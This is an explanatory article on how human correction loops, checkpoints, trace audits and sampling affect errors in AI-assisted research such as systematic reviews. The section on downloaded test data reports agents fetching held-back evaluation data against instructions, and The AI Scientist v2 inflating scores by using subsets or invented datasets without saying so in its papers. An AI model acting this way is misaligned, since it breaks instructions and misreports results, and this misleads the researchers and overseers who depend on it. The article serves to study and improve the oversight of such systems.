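# Human correction of AI-assisted research: how feedback loops work and when they reduce errors

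## What a correction loop is and how it can lower or raise errors

In AI-assisted research, people give part of the work to an AI system, such as searching the literature, extracting numbers from papers, running analyses or drafting findings. Some systems attempt the whole process, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys software that goes from choosing a problem to writing the manuscript. All of these systems make mistakes. Many let the user correct a result, and they keep the correction for later queries. A *correction loop* is the cycle in which a person reviews and corrects the output, and the system changes that output or later ones.

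Systematic reviews are a convenient example. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, often a medical one, and a meta-analysis pools their results into a single estimate. Someone first has to copy the numbers out of every paper, which is slow. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) reports that extracting the data from 536 papers by hand took about a year for one review of COVID-19 models.

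Suppose a team is reviewing trials of home telemonitoring for people with heart failure. It asks an AI system for the number of hospital admissions in the treated group and the comparison group of each of thirty trials. For one trial, the system swaps the two counts. A team member checks the paper, notices the swap and enters the correct figures. The team then asks how the risk of admission with telemonitoring compares with the risk without it across all thirty trials. The answer will be right only if the system uses the corrected figures. A month later, the team adds five more trials and wants the system to avoid making the same mistake in them.

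People have made this mistake. A 2013 assessment of published reviews, *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions*, found a meta-analysis that had reversed one trial's counts. The pooled risk ratio, which is the risk with telemonitoring divided by the risk without it, came out at 0.73 instead of 0.78. Current AI models make similar errors. For *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), researchers used a single prompt to ask Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for a cancer trial's results by subgroup, and it returned wrong values and missed one subgroup. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a more elaborate extraction system, got about 70% of values right on a strict measure, which counts a value only if it fully matches the reference answer and the system has found at least one excerpt in the paper to go with it. The same models got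 53% to 56% right when given a single prompt.

A *large language model* is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to perform language tasks. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. Typing a correction into a chat does not change them. The correction can influence an answer only while it is in the *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can take in at one time, including instructions, papers and the conversation so far. *Retrieval* works around this limit by using software to search an external store, such as a folder of papers or a file of past corrections, and put the matching passages into the context window. An *agent* is a model that can use tools to open files and run code, and can choose its next action with little supervision. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*,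 points out that the software around the model governs what the model receives and what persists. Whether a correction lasts until next month therefore depends mostly on that software.

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is a working version of the system in the example. It turns each paper on a prostate cancer trial into one row of a table with 133 columns, each with a written definition. One agent gets the whole paper in its context window, while another has to search for the pages it needs. A third extracts the values itself before it sees the other two sets and decides on an answer. When a reviewer's correction concerns what a column means, it becomes an edit to a written note for that column. Later extractions use the note, and the model weights don't change.

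### The steps a correction has to pass

A team's correction has a lasting benefit only if someone notices the error, the fix is right, the model acts on it, the system stores it, and the system later applies it to the right cases. Each of these five steps can fail on its own. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, about 59% of errors would end in a lasting correction.

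Correction loops often fail mainly because errors go unnoticed. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) had a program check models' chemical claims against reference databases and return the correct value whenever a claim failed. The program caught between 19% and 94% of the errors, depending on the type of claim, and the model repaired 80% to 97% of those caught. These percentages don't apply to human reviewers, who miss different errors than a database lookup does. But human reviewers also have to notice an error before they can fix it, and a swapped pair of admission counts looks as plausible as a correct pair.

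A correction may itself be wrong. In the COVID-19 review, paired human reviewers agreed on 74% of what they extracted, on average. Polat and colleagues found that a simple checker flagged 116 band-gap values as errors, although 107 of them were correct. Band gaps affect how materials conduct electricity. The models had reported experimental values, while the reference database held calculated ones, which tend to be lower. A reviewer who replaces a trial's correct twelve-month result with the six-month figure makes the same kind of mistake.

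The model then has to use the correction effectively. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that on one reasoning task, models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, yet accuracy barely changed. The models could identify doubtful answers but could not reliably fix them. Whether a revision succeeds depends largely on what the correction contains. When Polat and colleagues added a detector that raised an alarm without supplying a reference value, only 46% of the regenerated answers were correct.

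A correction that is stored and applied later needs a *scope*, the set of cases to which it should apply. The swapped counts concern one paper, and if the system turned that fix into a general rule, it would reverse correct counts in the other twenty-nine. But if the team decides that "admissions" should cover only admissions for heart failure, that decision applies to every trial, including those the system has already extracted. Such ambiguities are common, and Yuksekgonul and Zou observe in *AI Agents for Data Science* that language models often settle them by assumption instead of asking the user.

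### Counting errors before and after review

A short formula shows whether a round of review helps. Let *e* be the error rate before review, *d* the detection rate (the share of errors that the reviewer notices), *a* the share of noticed errors that actually get fixed, and *w* the share of correct outputs that review turns wrong. Then

**error rate after review = e − e·d·a + (1 − e)·w**

The middle term represents the errors removed, and the last term represents the errors added. New errors can arise when a reviewer overrules a correct value, when a model wrongly changes a neighbouring cell while repairing another, or when a stored correction is applied to a case outside its scope.

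Suppose a reviewer notices half of the errors (*d* = 0.5), gets 90% of those fixed (*a* = 0.9) and makes 1% of the correct values wrong (*w* = 0.01). These numbers are illustrative, and measured detection rates vary a lot. The example below applies them to 1,000 values from a weaker model and 1,000 from a stronger one.

| Out of 1,000 values | Weaker model, e = 8% | Stronger model, e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
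| Wrong before review | 80 | 10 |
| Errors fixed | 36 | 4.5 |
| Correct values turned wrong | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Wrong after review | 53.2 (about 5.3%) | 15.4 (about 1.5%) |

The reviewer is the same across the columns, but the stronger model left fewer errors to fix and more correct values that the reviewer could wrongly change. A loop that lowered errors with a weak model can therefore raise them with a strong one, and a team that upgrades its model can't assume that its old review routine still reduces errors.

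Correction neither lowers nor raises the number of errors when e = w / (d·a + w), which for this reviewer is about 2.2%. Reitich (2026) derives an equivalent condition in *Correction and Corruption*. To break even, the share of errors repaired has to be 3 times the share of correct outputs spoiled when 75% of outputs start out correct, and 19 times when 95% do. At 99% the factor is 99, so our imaginary reviewer would have to find and fix 99% of the stronger model's errors just to break even. Reducing *w* is more realistic. With detection and repair unchanged, the reviewer would reduce errors at a 1% error rate by spoiling fewer than one correct value in 220.

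Experiments with models that revise their own answers show the effect. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked individual answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, made 19% of its correct answers wrong on the second try, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because it had started with so few correct answers to lose. Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised far more carefully, making only about 2.5% of its correct answers wrong and fixing 27% of its wrong ones, but it had started above 92% accuracy and finished with four fewer correct answers. That loss is tiny, and the two runs used different settings, so the comparison illustrates the effect more than it proves it.

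A person checking an answer against the trial paper has new evidence, which a model rereading its own answer does not, and this should keep *w* low. The results of Polat and colleagues, whose checker also used outside facts, are consistent with this. For molecular formulas, the same accounting predicted an error rate of 4.5% after correction, and they observed 4%. The error rate of one open model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 46% to 1%. GPT-5.5 went from 1% to 0%, so checking does not always make a strong model worse. On physical constants, though, the strongest models were already almost always right, and checking made them slightly less accurate. Checking can therefore add errors when the initial error rate is low, but this risk disappears if it almost never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

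All of these rates can change for the same reviewer or model. Reitich found that giving a model extra helper material raised the number of working programs it broke from 28 to 100, out of 357. The detection rate can also change with the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer with information on how error-prone the drafts were checked more as the error rate rose, and in almost every case it checked either everything or nothing. If people behave at all similarly, a detection rate measured with last year's model is a poor guide to the rate with this year's.

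Anyone who runs a loop therefore needs to record both the errors fixed and the errors added, on the same items, because neither number can be worked out from the total score alone. Reitich works through an earlier result in which GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after it revised its answers. It may have fixed none of its 9 errors and spoiled 8 correct answers, or fixed all 9 and spoiled 17. Published claims should be checked for both numbers too. Ahuja and colleagues report 91.7% accuracy for their system alone and 95.2% after review of 15.6% of the table's cells, but the higher figure assumes that the reviewer corrects every wrong cell in the review queue, with *a* equal to 1 and *w* equal to 0 in the formula.

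Review also takes time, and some errors do more damage than others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the rule that a value should be reviewed only if the drop in its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss an error would cause, exceeds the cost of the review. For the weaker model above, review lowers that chance by about 2.7 percentage points, so if an error would cause a $1,000 loss, checking the value is worth up to about $27. Under this rule, an admission count might be worth checking when the spelling of a hospital name is not.

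### Three meanings of reliability

So far "error" has meant a wrong value in a table. People who call a research system reliable may mean that individual values are right, that an overall estimate is unbiased (its errors do not make it too high or too low on average), or that a conclusion holds up. A correction loop can improve one of these without changing the others.

In the real telemonitoring case, the swapped counts were plainly wrong, and they moved the estimate from 0.78 to 0.73. The result was statistically significant either way, so the conclusion that telemonitoring reduces admissions still held. But the swap also made the trials' results appear to vary no more than expected by chance. With the correct counts, an estimated 46% of the variation between trials reflected real differences, which matters for judging whether telemonitoring works everywhere.

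An estimate can be biased even when most of the individual values behind it are correct. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a simple regression on AI-labelled outcomes is unbiased only if the labelling errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. In a hypothetical trial, each arm has 1,000 patients and 200 admissions, so the treatment has no effect. A model reads the records and misses a quarter of the admissions in the treated arm and none in the other. It labels 97.5% of patients correctly, but the estimated risk ratio is 0.75, which wrongly suggests that the treatment has a sizeable benefit. If a reviewer finds and fixes half of the misses, accuracy rises to nearly 99%, but the risk ratio is still 0.88 instead of the true value of 1.

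*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested language models that infer people's race from their names and found that the accuracy of the labels carried over only partly to the estimates researchers report. One reason was that the models returned labels for only some of the names, and those names were not a representative subset. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that replacing some of a model's labels with human ones and leaving the rest alone can still give a biased estimate. Statistical methods can remove the bias, but only if researchers know how likely each case was to be sent to a human. Removing it is difficult for a team that checks only the cases the system flagged, because the system's misses are among the unflagged cases, where, as *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) notes, they are hard to measure.

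Replications of human-made reviews suggest that data errors usually leave the conclusions unchanged, although *EviStreams* (2026) warns that one wrong sample size can affect a pooled estimate and then a clinical recommendation. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated ten meta-analyses. Of 46 extracted estimates, 19 differed from the originals for reasons other than software. Five of the ten pooled results differed by more than 10% in the estimate or the width of its confidence interval. After the replicators fixed their own mistakes, none had changed direction or statistical significance. A 2017 methodological review, *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, describes a similar check of 42 reviews, in which half contained errors but no conclusion changed.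 However, ten meta-analyses is a small sample, and Hamilton and colleagues cite an older study of irritable bowel treatments in which errors reversed the statistical significance of 4 out of 16 results.

A conclusion can also be wrong even when every value is right. Zhu gives the example of someone who asks an AI agent whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more. The agent compares step counts with hours of sleep and finds a pattern, but the pattern depends on a few days with hardly any steps, when the person may have taken their watch off. The watch counted steps accurately and the agent calculated correctly. Only the person knows whether they wore the watch, and checking the table cell by cell would not reveal this.

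## Where to place human checks and what reviewers need to see

The person who took off their watch could mention this before the agent chooses an analysis, while the agent is working, or after it has written up the result. If they mention it early, the agent can leave out the affected days from the start instead of having to redo the analysis after the write-up. Someone who reads only the report may never think to ask about the watch.

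A *checkpoint* is a point in the work where the system stops or saves its state so that a person can inspect, redirect or restore it. The table compares four places to put a human check. A team can use more than one.

| The person... | Cost | Errors the check can still stop | Errors likely to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves the plan | A few minutes, before most of the spending | The wrong question, dataset or measure | Anything that goes wrong while the agents carry out the plan |
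| reviews each stage | One interruption per stage | Mistakes that later stages would build on | Mistakes deep in a stage's code |
| chooses the next hypothesis between rounds | One decision per round, plus the time to understand the results so far | Meaningless or unpromising lines of research | Mistakes inside a round, unless the person looks beyond the summary |
| reads only the final report | One reading, but a serious error can mean starting again | Contradictions and overstated conclusions | Anything the report omits or misstates |

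### Plans, stages and sections

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system in which a person supplies a research idea and agents search the literature, write a plan, prepare data, run experiments, interpret the results and write a report. In "co-pilot" mode, the system stops after every stage so the person can review the work. The person then either lets the system continue or has it repeat the stage using their notes, which might ask it to add a missing paper.

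Their cost figures show why checking the plan early saves money. A full run with OpenAI's o1-preview, a strong model at the time, cost $13.10 and took about 103 minutes. The literature search and the plan accounted for 35 cents and just under three minutes of that. A reviewer who notices a bad plan only in the finished report has to pay for nearly everything again.

Some mistakes also become harder to see once the plan is settled. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave Agent Laboratory a task with two equally valid measures of accuracy. When one of them came first in the instructions, the system used only that measure in all 20 runs. With the order reversed, it used both in 17 of 20. It chose the measures while planning and didn't change them later. In another test, it was given a list of 20 datasets and picked the first four in 82% of the runs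 where it picked any. A person approving the plan could have asked why it picked those four, but in a finished report the choice would not stand out.

Human involvement seems to have improved Agent Laboratory's papers somewhat. Outside reviewers gave the co-pilot papers, which researchers helped steer, an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for papers the system wrote alone and about 5.9 for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Scores for quality and soundness rose, while those for significance and contribution hardly moved. The comparison is loose because half of the co-pilot papers were on topics the researchers had picked. Researchers can also ask for a change at a checkpoint and still not get it. Those who steered the papers were less impressed with them than the outside reviewers were, and Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty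 of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind.

*TSASSISTANT* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sections of a document. The system, developed at the drug company Roche, drafts reports on whether acting on a particular molecule in the body could harm patients. Separate agents write the sections on genetics, clinical evidence and so on, and other agents combine these into an overall risk assessment. Experts review individual sections because a mistake in one, such as a wrong result from mice that lack the gene, would otherwise carry over into the risk assessment. Zheng and colleagues describe this review as happening after each section in one passage and after the first full draft in another. If it happens after the full draft, the risk assessment has already been written, so someone has to rerun it whenever an expert corrects a section that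 feeds into it.

One study tested expert revision requests by making 12 of them, each on a fresh copy of a report. An expert then labelled all 470 sentences that changed. About 73% of the changes were improvements, and 5% did harm by adding a factual error or losing correct information. Requests to add missing material did harm in 2.6% of the changed sentences, compared with 14.3% for requests to make sections consistent. These figures come from one person's labels and only 12 requests, but they suggest that a reviewer should reread more than the requested change when a correction affects several sections.

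A check can be very brief if the person sees intermediate results. *CellMaster* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that names the types of cells in a tissue sample from the genes that are active in each group of cells. The system proposes names, picks genes that should distinguish the types, plots their activity and revises its answers over several rounds. Across nine datasets it averaged 0.602 on a scale where a full match with the published label scores 1 and a partial match 0.5. When an expert could add up to three one-sentence hints per round, such as "Explore additional immune subtypes", the score rose by 0.115 on average. An expert who recognised a well-known dataset might have hinted toward the published answer, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tissue.

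Extra rounds without hints didn't keep helping. On liver cells, CellMaster's score rose from 0.179 in the first round to 0.607 in the fourth, then fell to 0.482 in the fifth. CellMaster had reopened groups it had already named and dropped a gene that identifies immature liver cells, so it mislabelled one of those groups. Its interface has a button that locks finished labels. Any loop that runs for many rounds needs a similar lock, because otherwise the agents can undo work a person has already checked.

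### Choosing the next hypothesis in DiscoveryAgent

A person who has to approve every stage of a long project can end up supervising all day. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system released in November 2026 that asks for a decision only between rounds of research. In each round, a "director" agent tests one hypothesis. It sends requests one at a time to agents that write code or search the web, and reads their reports before deciding what to try next. At the end of the round, the system adds the findings to a running summary and stops for a person's decision.

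Another agent then proposes several hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan. The scientist can accept one, edit it, ask for new ones or write their own. They can also add general guidance, such as to avoid causal language. The agents then work alone until the next round ends. In a case study on home insurance, an economist supplied the hypotheses for six rounds in which the agents handled 150 requests.

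Queen and colleagues tested this kind of steering on a problem from protein science. Changing one building block of a protein can impair its function, and laboratories measure such effects in experiments called assays. The system had to build a model that predicts the effects measured in 217 assays. The score was the rank correlation between predictions and measurements, which is 1 when the model ranks all the changes correctly and around 0 when it ranks them at random.

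In one run, the system chose its own hypotheses and combined scores from existing models. In the other, a machine-learning scientist with experience of proteins intervened before each of ten rounds and pushed the agents to learn the effects directly from the measurements. The steered run reached a median correlation of 0.551, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous run, and did better on 134 of the 217 assays.

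This is weak evidence for steering. The difference between the two finished models is statistically significant, but there was only one run of each kind, and a second autonomous run might have beaten the steered one. The steered run also used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write code for the first eight of its eleven rounds, while the autonomous run used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A simpler coding agent scored 0.530 with Opus and 0.505 with Sonnet. That gap is slightly larger than the one between the steered and autonomous runs, although it could be due to chance. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the advantage to steering alone.

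In their case studies, a computational biologist using the system to study immune cells found that its first hypotheses often needed heavy editing before they addressed a meaningful biological question. The agents also tended to run many statistical tests and emphasise the ones that passed a strict threshold. An expert who reads the results between rounds can notice both problems.

The biologist didn't notice at the time that the agents had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names. The agents had treated all genes starting with "CD" as related, which makes no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. Someone found the mistake only later, when examining the code and records behind the summary.

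### Auditing the research trace

The *research trace* is the record of code, data, logs and intermediate results behind a finding. DiscoveryAgent saves its full state after every request, along with a readable account of what the agents asked and found. It also keeps every version of the code, labelled by round and request. This is far too much for a person to read, so the system includes *audit agents*, which take no part in the research and answer questions about the trace. A scientist can ask one where a number came from or why the agents dropped a variable. The standard audit agent can only read the files. Another version can rerun an analysis but saves its work in a separate folder so that it can't alter the original.

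Queen and colleagues tested how well an AI auditor spots false claims. They took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report and falsified 25 of them, for example by changing a number or deleting a stated limitation. They did this five times with different selections. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

They scored it with F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms:

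**F1 = 2 × false claims flagged / (all claims flagged + all false claims present)**

If 25 claims are false and an auditor flags 20 claims, 18 of them correctly, it scores 2 × 18 / (20 + 25) = 0.8. A perfect auditor scores 1. With the full trace, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965, about the score for missing one of the 25 false claims in this example and wrongly flagging one true claim. With the report alone, it scored 0.268.

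The second number is lower than it may look, because an auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. The auditor must have left most of the false claims unflagged. It may have been sensibly cautious, since "uncertain" counted as a miss. Either way, a reader with only the report usually can't tell that someone has changed a 43 to a 34.

The high score also needs careful interpretation. Half of the claims in the test were false, which is hopefully far from normal. If one claim in 50 were false and the auditor wrongly flagged one true claim in 25, it would raise about two false alarms for every real error. The test also measured only whether the claims matched the trace. If the agents had made a mistake in the analysis and reported the result faithfully, the claim would have counted as correct.

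How the system organises the trace also affects what auditors find. The same auditor did worse with traces from two other systems. One report gave a data coverage figure as 58.7% when the true value was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary pointed to another file that contained the true value. Another report had lost its warning that the agents had used the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was spread across separate experiments. It helps to keep each result together with its warnings and the code that produced it.

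#### The "14 times" result

Queen and colleagues also report that scientists working with an audit agent found 14 times as many errors as scientists reviewing by hand. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review an AI-written paper that contained 36 planted errors. Four got only the paper and the code, while the other four also got the saved checkpoints and an audit agent. Those with the agent found an average of 3.50 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for those without it.

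An average of 0.25 across four people means that one person found one error. If the group had found one more, the reported ratio would have been 7 instead of 14. The ratio is therefore very unstable, although 14 finds against one is still a big difference. Even with an audit agent, a typical reviewer missed about 90% of the 36 planted errors, and at least 22 were not found by any of the four reviewers who had one.

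Reviewers in the code group could not use any AI tools, although most researchers today could ask a coding agent to check a paper against its code. They also lacked the checkpoints, and some of the planted errors may have been detectable only from those. The study shows that reviewers did better with both AI help and a full trace than with neither. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary AI assistant would have shown how much the trace itself contributes.

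The audit agent also made mistakes. In one session it reported a numerical inconsistency, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that explained it. Of the 33 problems the audit group reported, 19 matched no planted error, and the study doesn't establish how many of those were real.

#### Downloaded test data and a rollback

A more serious problem in the autonomous protein run was its use of held-back data, the measurements researchers set aside until the end to judge a predictive model fairly. An audit agent noticed that the run was using a file of stored predictions and traced the file to a download of this data, which violated the agents' instructions. A reviewer would not have found the violation by reading the plan, which followed the rules, or the final report, which would have shown an excellent score.

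Because the trace showed when the download happened, Queen and colleagues could restore the checkpoint from the end of round five. They blocked the relevant websites, restricted the agents' access to files and resumed from round six. Later audits found no further access to the test data. Without the checkpoints, they would have had to discard the whole run or try to work out which results the test data had contaminated. They excluded Kosmos, a competing system, from the protein comparison because it had fetched the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

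Luo and colleagues had found similar problems a year earlier. They deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that a model evaluated on the full test set could score no more than about 80% or 70%. A system called The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. The code showed that it had often used only a small part of the data or invented a new dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

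The researchers then had an AI auditor look for four kinds of flaw: badly chosen datasets, leaked test data, misused measures and selective reporting of good results. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They had to insert some of the flaws by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them. The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

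This auditor did worse than the one in the DiscoveryAgent test, but it was an older model with a harder task. It had to judge whether a method was sound, while GPT-5.6-Sol mostly had to compare a claim with a record. The older model also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given flaw, more than three quarters of its warnings would be false. Its warnings can help a person decide where to look, but a team shouldn't reject work based on them alone.

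### Making a long trace readable

People can miss errors even when they have the whole trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. The estimate was in the trace, among long descriptions of every click.

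The second study tested shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another listed the task's requirements, which of them the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart and 65% of the time with the list. The tasks differed between displays, so this comparison is only suggestive. The participants' explanations also suggest that the list works better. A flowchart makes almost any process look reasonable, and participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

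In the third study, people using a new display based on the list found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

For the review of heart failure trials, a useful screen would list the trials where the system found no admission count, show the definition of "admission" the system used, and link each number to the page it came from. A list of the system's steps ("searched paper, extracted table, checked values") would be much less helpful, because it would look the same whether or not the system had swapped the counts.

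### What AI reviewers and people miss

AI reviewers are better at finding particular errors than at judging whether research is good. Schmidgall and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave Agent Laboratory's autonomous papers an average score of 6.1 out of 10, while people scored them 3.8. Those were older models, but newer ones also have gaps.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through 11 AI systems. The best one, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Together the systems caught 93 because they missed different errors, so disagreement between models can help a team decide what to check. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, no system flagged that Litvak had deleted the details of the study's preregistration and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without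 that statement, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many measures and published only the ones that worked.

GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Litvak didn't check how many were wrong, so the benchmark shows what these systems can find but not how much time people would waste on false alarms.

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda et al., 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 student projects at the University of Michigan. The students had fitted statistical models to data such as disease outbreaks or share prices. About five other students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked their comments. Four versions of an AI reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the reports and the code. On average, each version raised only about a third of the problems the people had raised.

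The AI reviewers found plausible bugs that people had overlooked. In one epidemic model, the code counted recoveries instead of new infections, but it ran without an error message. The human reviewers raised 271 problems that all four AI versions missed. More than half of these concerned the meaning of a result or the logic of an argument, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the statistical test. Others required knowledge of the field. One reviewer noticed that a project hadn't adjusted share prices for stock splits, so a split could look like a crash. The human reviewers were students, and specialists might have caught more bugs and more problems of interpretation.

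In the same study, a checklist helped AI reviewers notice some omissions. One version had a 13-item checklist and notes from the course. In projects from one semester, it pointed out a missing comparison with a simpler model in about 13 of 16 cases, while the version without a checklist never did. But the versions with a checklist paid less attention to coding errors, and overall they didn't clearly raise a larger share of the concerns that humans had raised. A team could therefore run one AI review with a checklist and another without.

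It makes sense, then, to have an AI auditor compare claims with code and data, and to save people's time for the questions it handles badly. These include whether the measure captures what the team wants to know, and whether a result has an ordinary explanation that the agents wouldn't know about, like a watch left on a bedside table. Even good answers to these questions cover only the analysis under review, and another defensible analysis of the same data might reach the opposite conclusion.

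### Signs of a badly placed check

The most obvious sign is that people approve results without opening the trace. Software can record whether reviewers looked at the evidence before clicking "approve". If they almost never do, the check adds little but delay, and it may lead others to think that someone has verified the work. One participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence, may be part of the reason. But people also skip the evidence when reading it would take longer than doing the task themselves.

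Reviewers' reasons for approving a result can also show whether anyone checked it. "The count matches the second table in the paper" shows that someone did. "The steps look sensible" is a worrying reason, because participants often gave it for accepting wrong answers.

A check is too late if the reviewer keeps finding problems that are no longer practical to fix. If comments on the final report are mostly about the choice of data or the definition of an outcome, the team should have reviewers check the plan instead. If experts keep correcting the same fact in several sections, they should review the section it came from before other agents use that section.

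Sometimes a check comes at the right time but gives the reviewer too few options. People in the same study wanted to go back to the step that went wrong, change it and continue from there, or to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for permission. A reviewer who can only accept everything or start again will probably accept a lot of flawed work.

A team can also test its checks by planting a few errors in a copy of a real result, such as two swapped admission counts or a missing exclusion rule, and sending it through the usual review. If the reviewers approve the copy, the team should find out whether they had the evidence they needed and whether they opened it.

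## Choosing which outputs to check

A team with thirty heart failure trials can check every admission count against the papers in a day or two, but a team with 10,000 abstracts usually has to choose which outputs to check. The best choice depends on whether the team needs every value to be right or only needs an accurate proportion or average of them.

Checking everything serves both purposes, as long as reviewers correct more values than they make wrong. People without time for that tend to check what looks wrong. This catches a record of a hospital with more admissions than patients, but not two plausible counts that were swapped. It also leaves no record of which outputs had any chance of being checked, and reviewers may look hardest at results they don't like.

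*Triage* means sending human reviewers the outputs judged most likely to be wrong, based on a fixed signal such as disagreement between two models. If the signal is good, this is the most efficient way to improve a table. A *random audit sample* is a set of outputs drawn with known probabilities, whether or not they look wrong. Checking it fixes few errors because most of the outputs are already right. But it shows how common errors are across all outputs, including those nobody suspected, which is necessary for an unbiased estimate.

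### Triage by disagreement

EviSearch, which turns prostate cancer trials into rows of a table, uses disagreement between its first two agents to choose which outputs to check. One agent receives the whole paper, including images of its pages. The other searches only the text, so it can't find a number that appears only in a figure. Ahuja and colleagues expected these differences to lead the agents to make partly different mistakes.

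A third agent chooses the final value. A separate verifier then reads the cited page and works out its own answer before comparing it with that value. A cell goes into the review queue if the first two agents disagree or if the verifier can't reproduce the final value. The reviewer sees the competing values beside the page they came from.

The review queue held 15.6% of the cells and 40% of the errors. About 27% of the queued cells were wrong. Correcting them raised accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, while reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cells would have raised it to 93.00%.

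Both results assume a perfect reviewer. The hypothetical reviewer from the first section, who fixes 45% of errors and spoils 1% of correct values, would bring the triaged table to only about 93.2% accuracy. A real reviewer would probably do better, since two competing values on the screen are a strong hint. The accuracy figures come from an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, which compared the table with clinicians' reference values in a single disease area.

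The other 60% of the errors were in cells where the agents agreed and the verifier raised no objection. By the same figures, about 7.5% of the cells outside the queue were wrong. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, which may be one reason they made so many of the same mistakes.

The two agents often agreed that a paper didn't report a value. If the reviewer also checked every cell that both agents had left empty, accuracy would reach 98.04%, but the reviewer would have to read 63.4% of the table. Checking a cell in the queue improved accuracy about four times as much, on average, as checking an empty one. Errors were barely more common in the empty cells than in the remaining ones, so once the reviewer has finished the queue, disagreement gives almost no guidance on where to look next.

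A second agent built on a different model might expose some of these shared errors. *Benchmark Illusion* found that pairs of leading models that each scored above 60% on a large multiple-choice test disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. More disagreement also lengthens the queue, so a team would need to check that the extra cells contain enough errors to be worth reading.

Using such a signal to flag values for a person to check is safer than using it to delete them automatically. Ahuja and colleagues tried a version of EviSearch that dropped any value the verifier couldn't reproduce, and 53% of the values it dropped for this reason were correct.

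### A better table and a worse estimate

Suppose a model labels 10,000 abstracts by whether each reports a randomised trial, and the team wants to know what share of them do. The model flags 3,000 abstracts, 500 of them wrongly, and misses 400 that do report a trial. The true number is therefore 2,500 + 400 = 2,900, or 29%.

The model's figure of 30% is nearly right, even though 9% of its labels are wrong, because its 500 false flags and 400 misses almost cancel out.

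The team then checks every flagged abstract and removes the 500 false flags. Only 4% of the labels are still wrong, but the estimate falls to 2,500 out of 10,000, or 25%. It was one point too high before the review and is now four points too low.

| What the team checks | Number of checks | Labels still wrong | Estimated share (true share 29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9% | 30% |
| Every flagged abstract | 3,000 | 4% | 25% |
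| A random sample of 500 | 500 | about 8.6% | 29%, within about 2.8 points |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0% | 29% |

The table assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Even so, 3,000 checks produce a worse estimate than no checks, because they remove only the errors that push the estimate up. The reviewers would have no reason to suspect this, since they found 500 real errors and every correction was right.

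This example is deliberately lopsided. A queue like EviSearch's can contain errors in both directions, but the errors inside it may not balance those outside, and the team can find out only by checking some cells outside the queue.

### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

A random sample of 500 abstracts would contain, on average, 25 of the false flags and 20 of the misses. Correcting those 45 labels would barely improve the table. They are much more useful for measuring how far off the model's total is.

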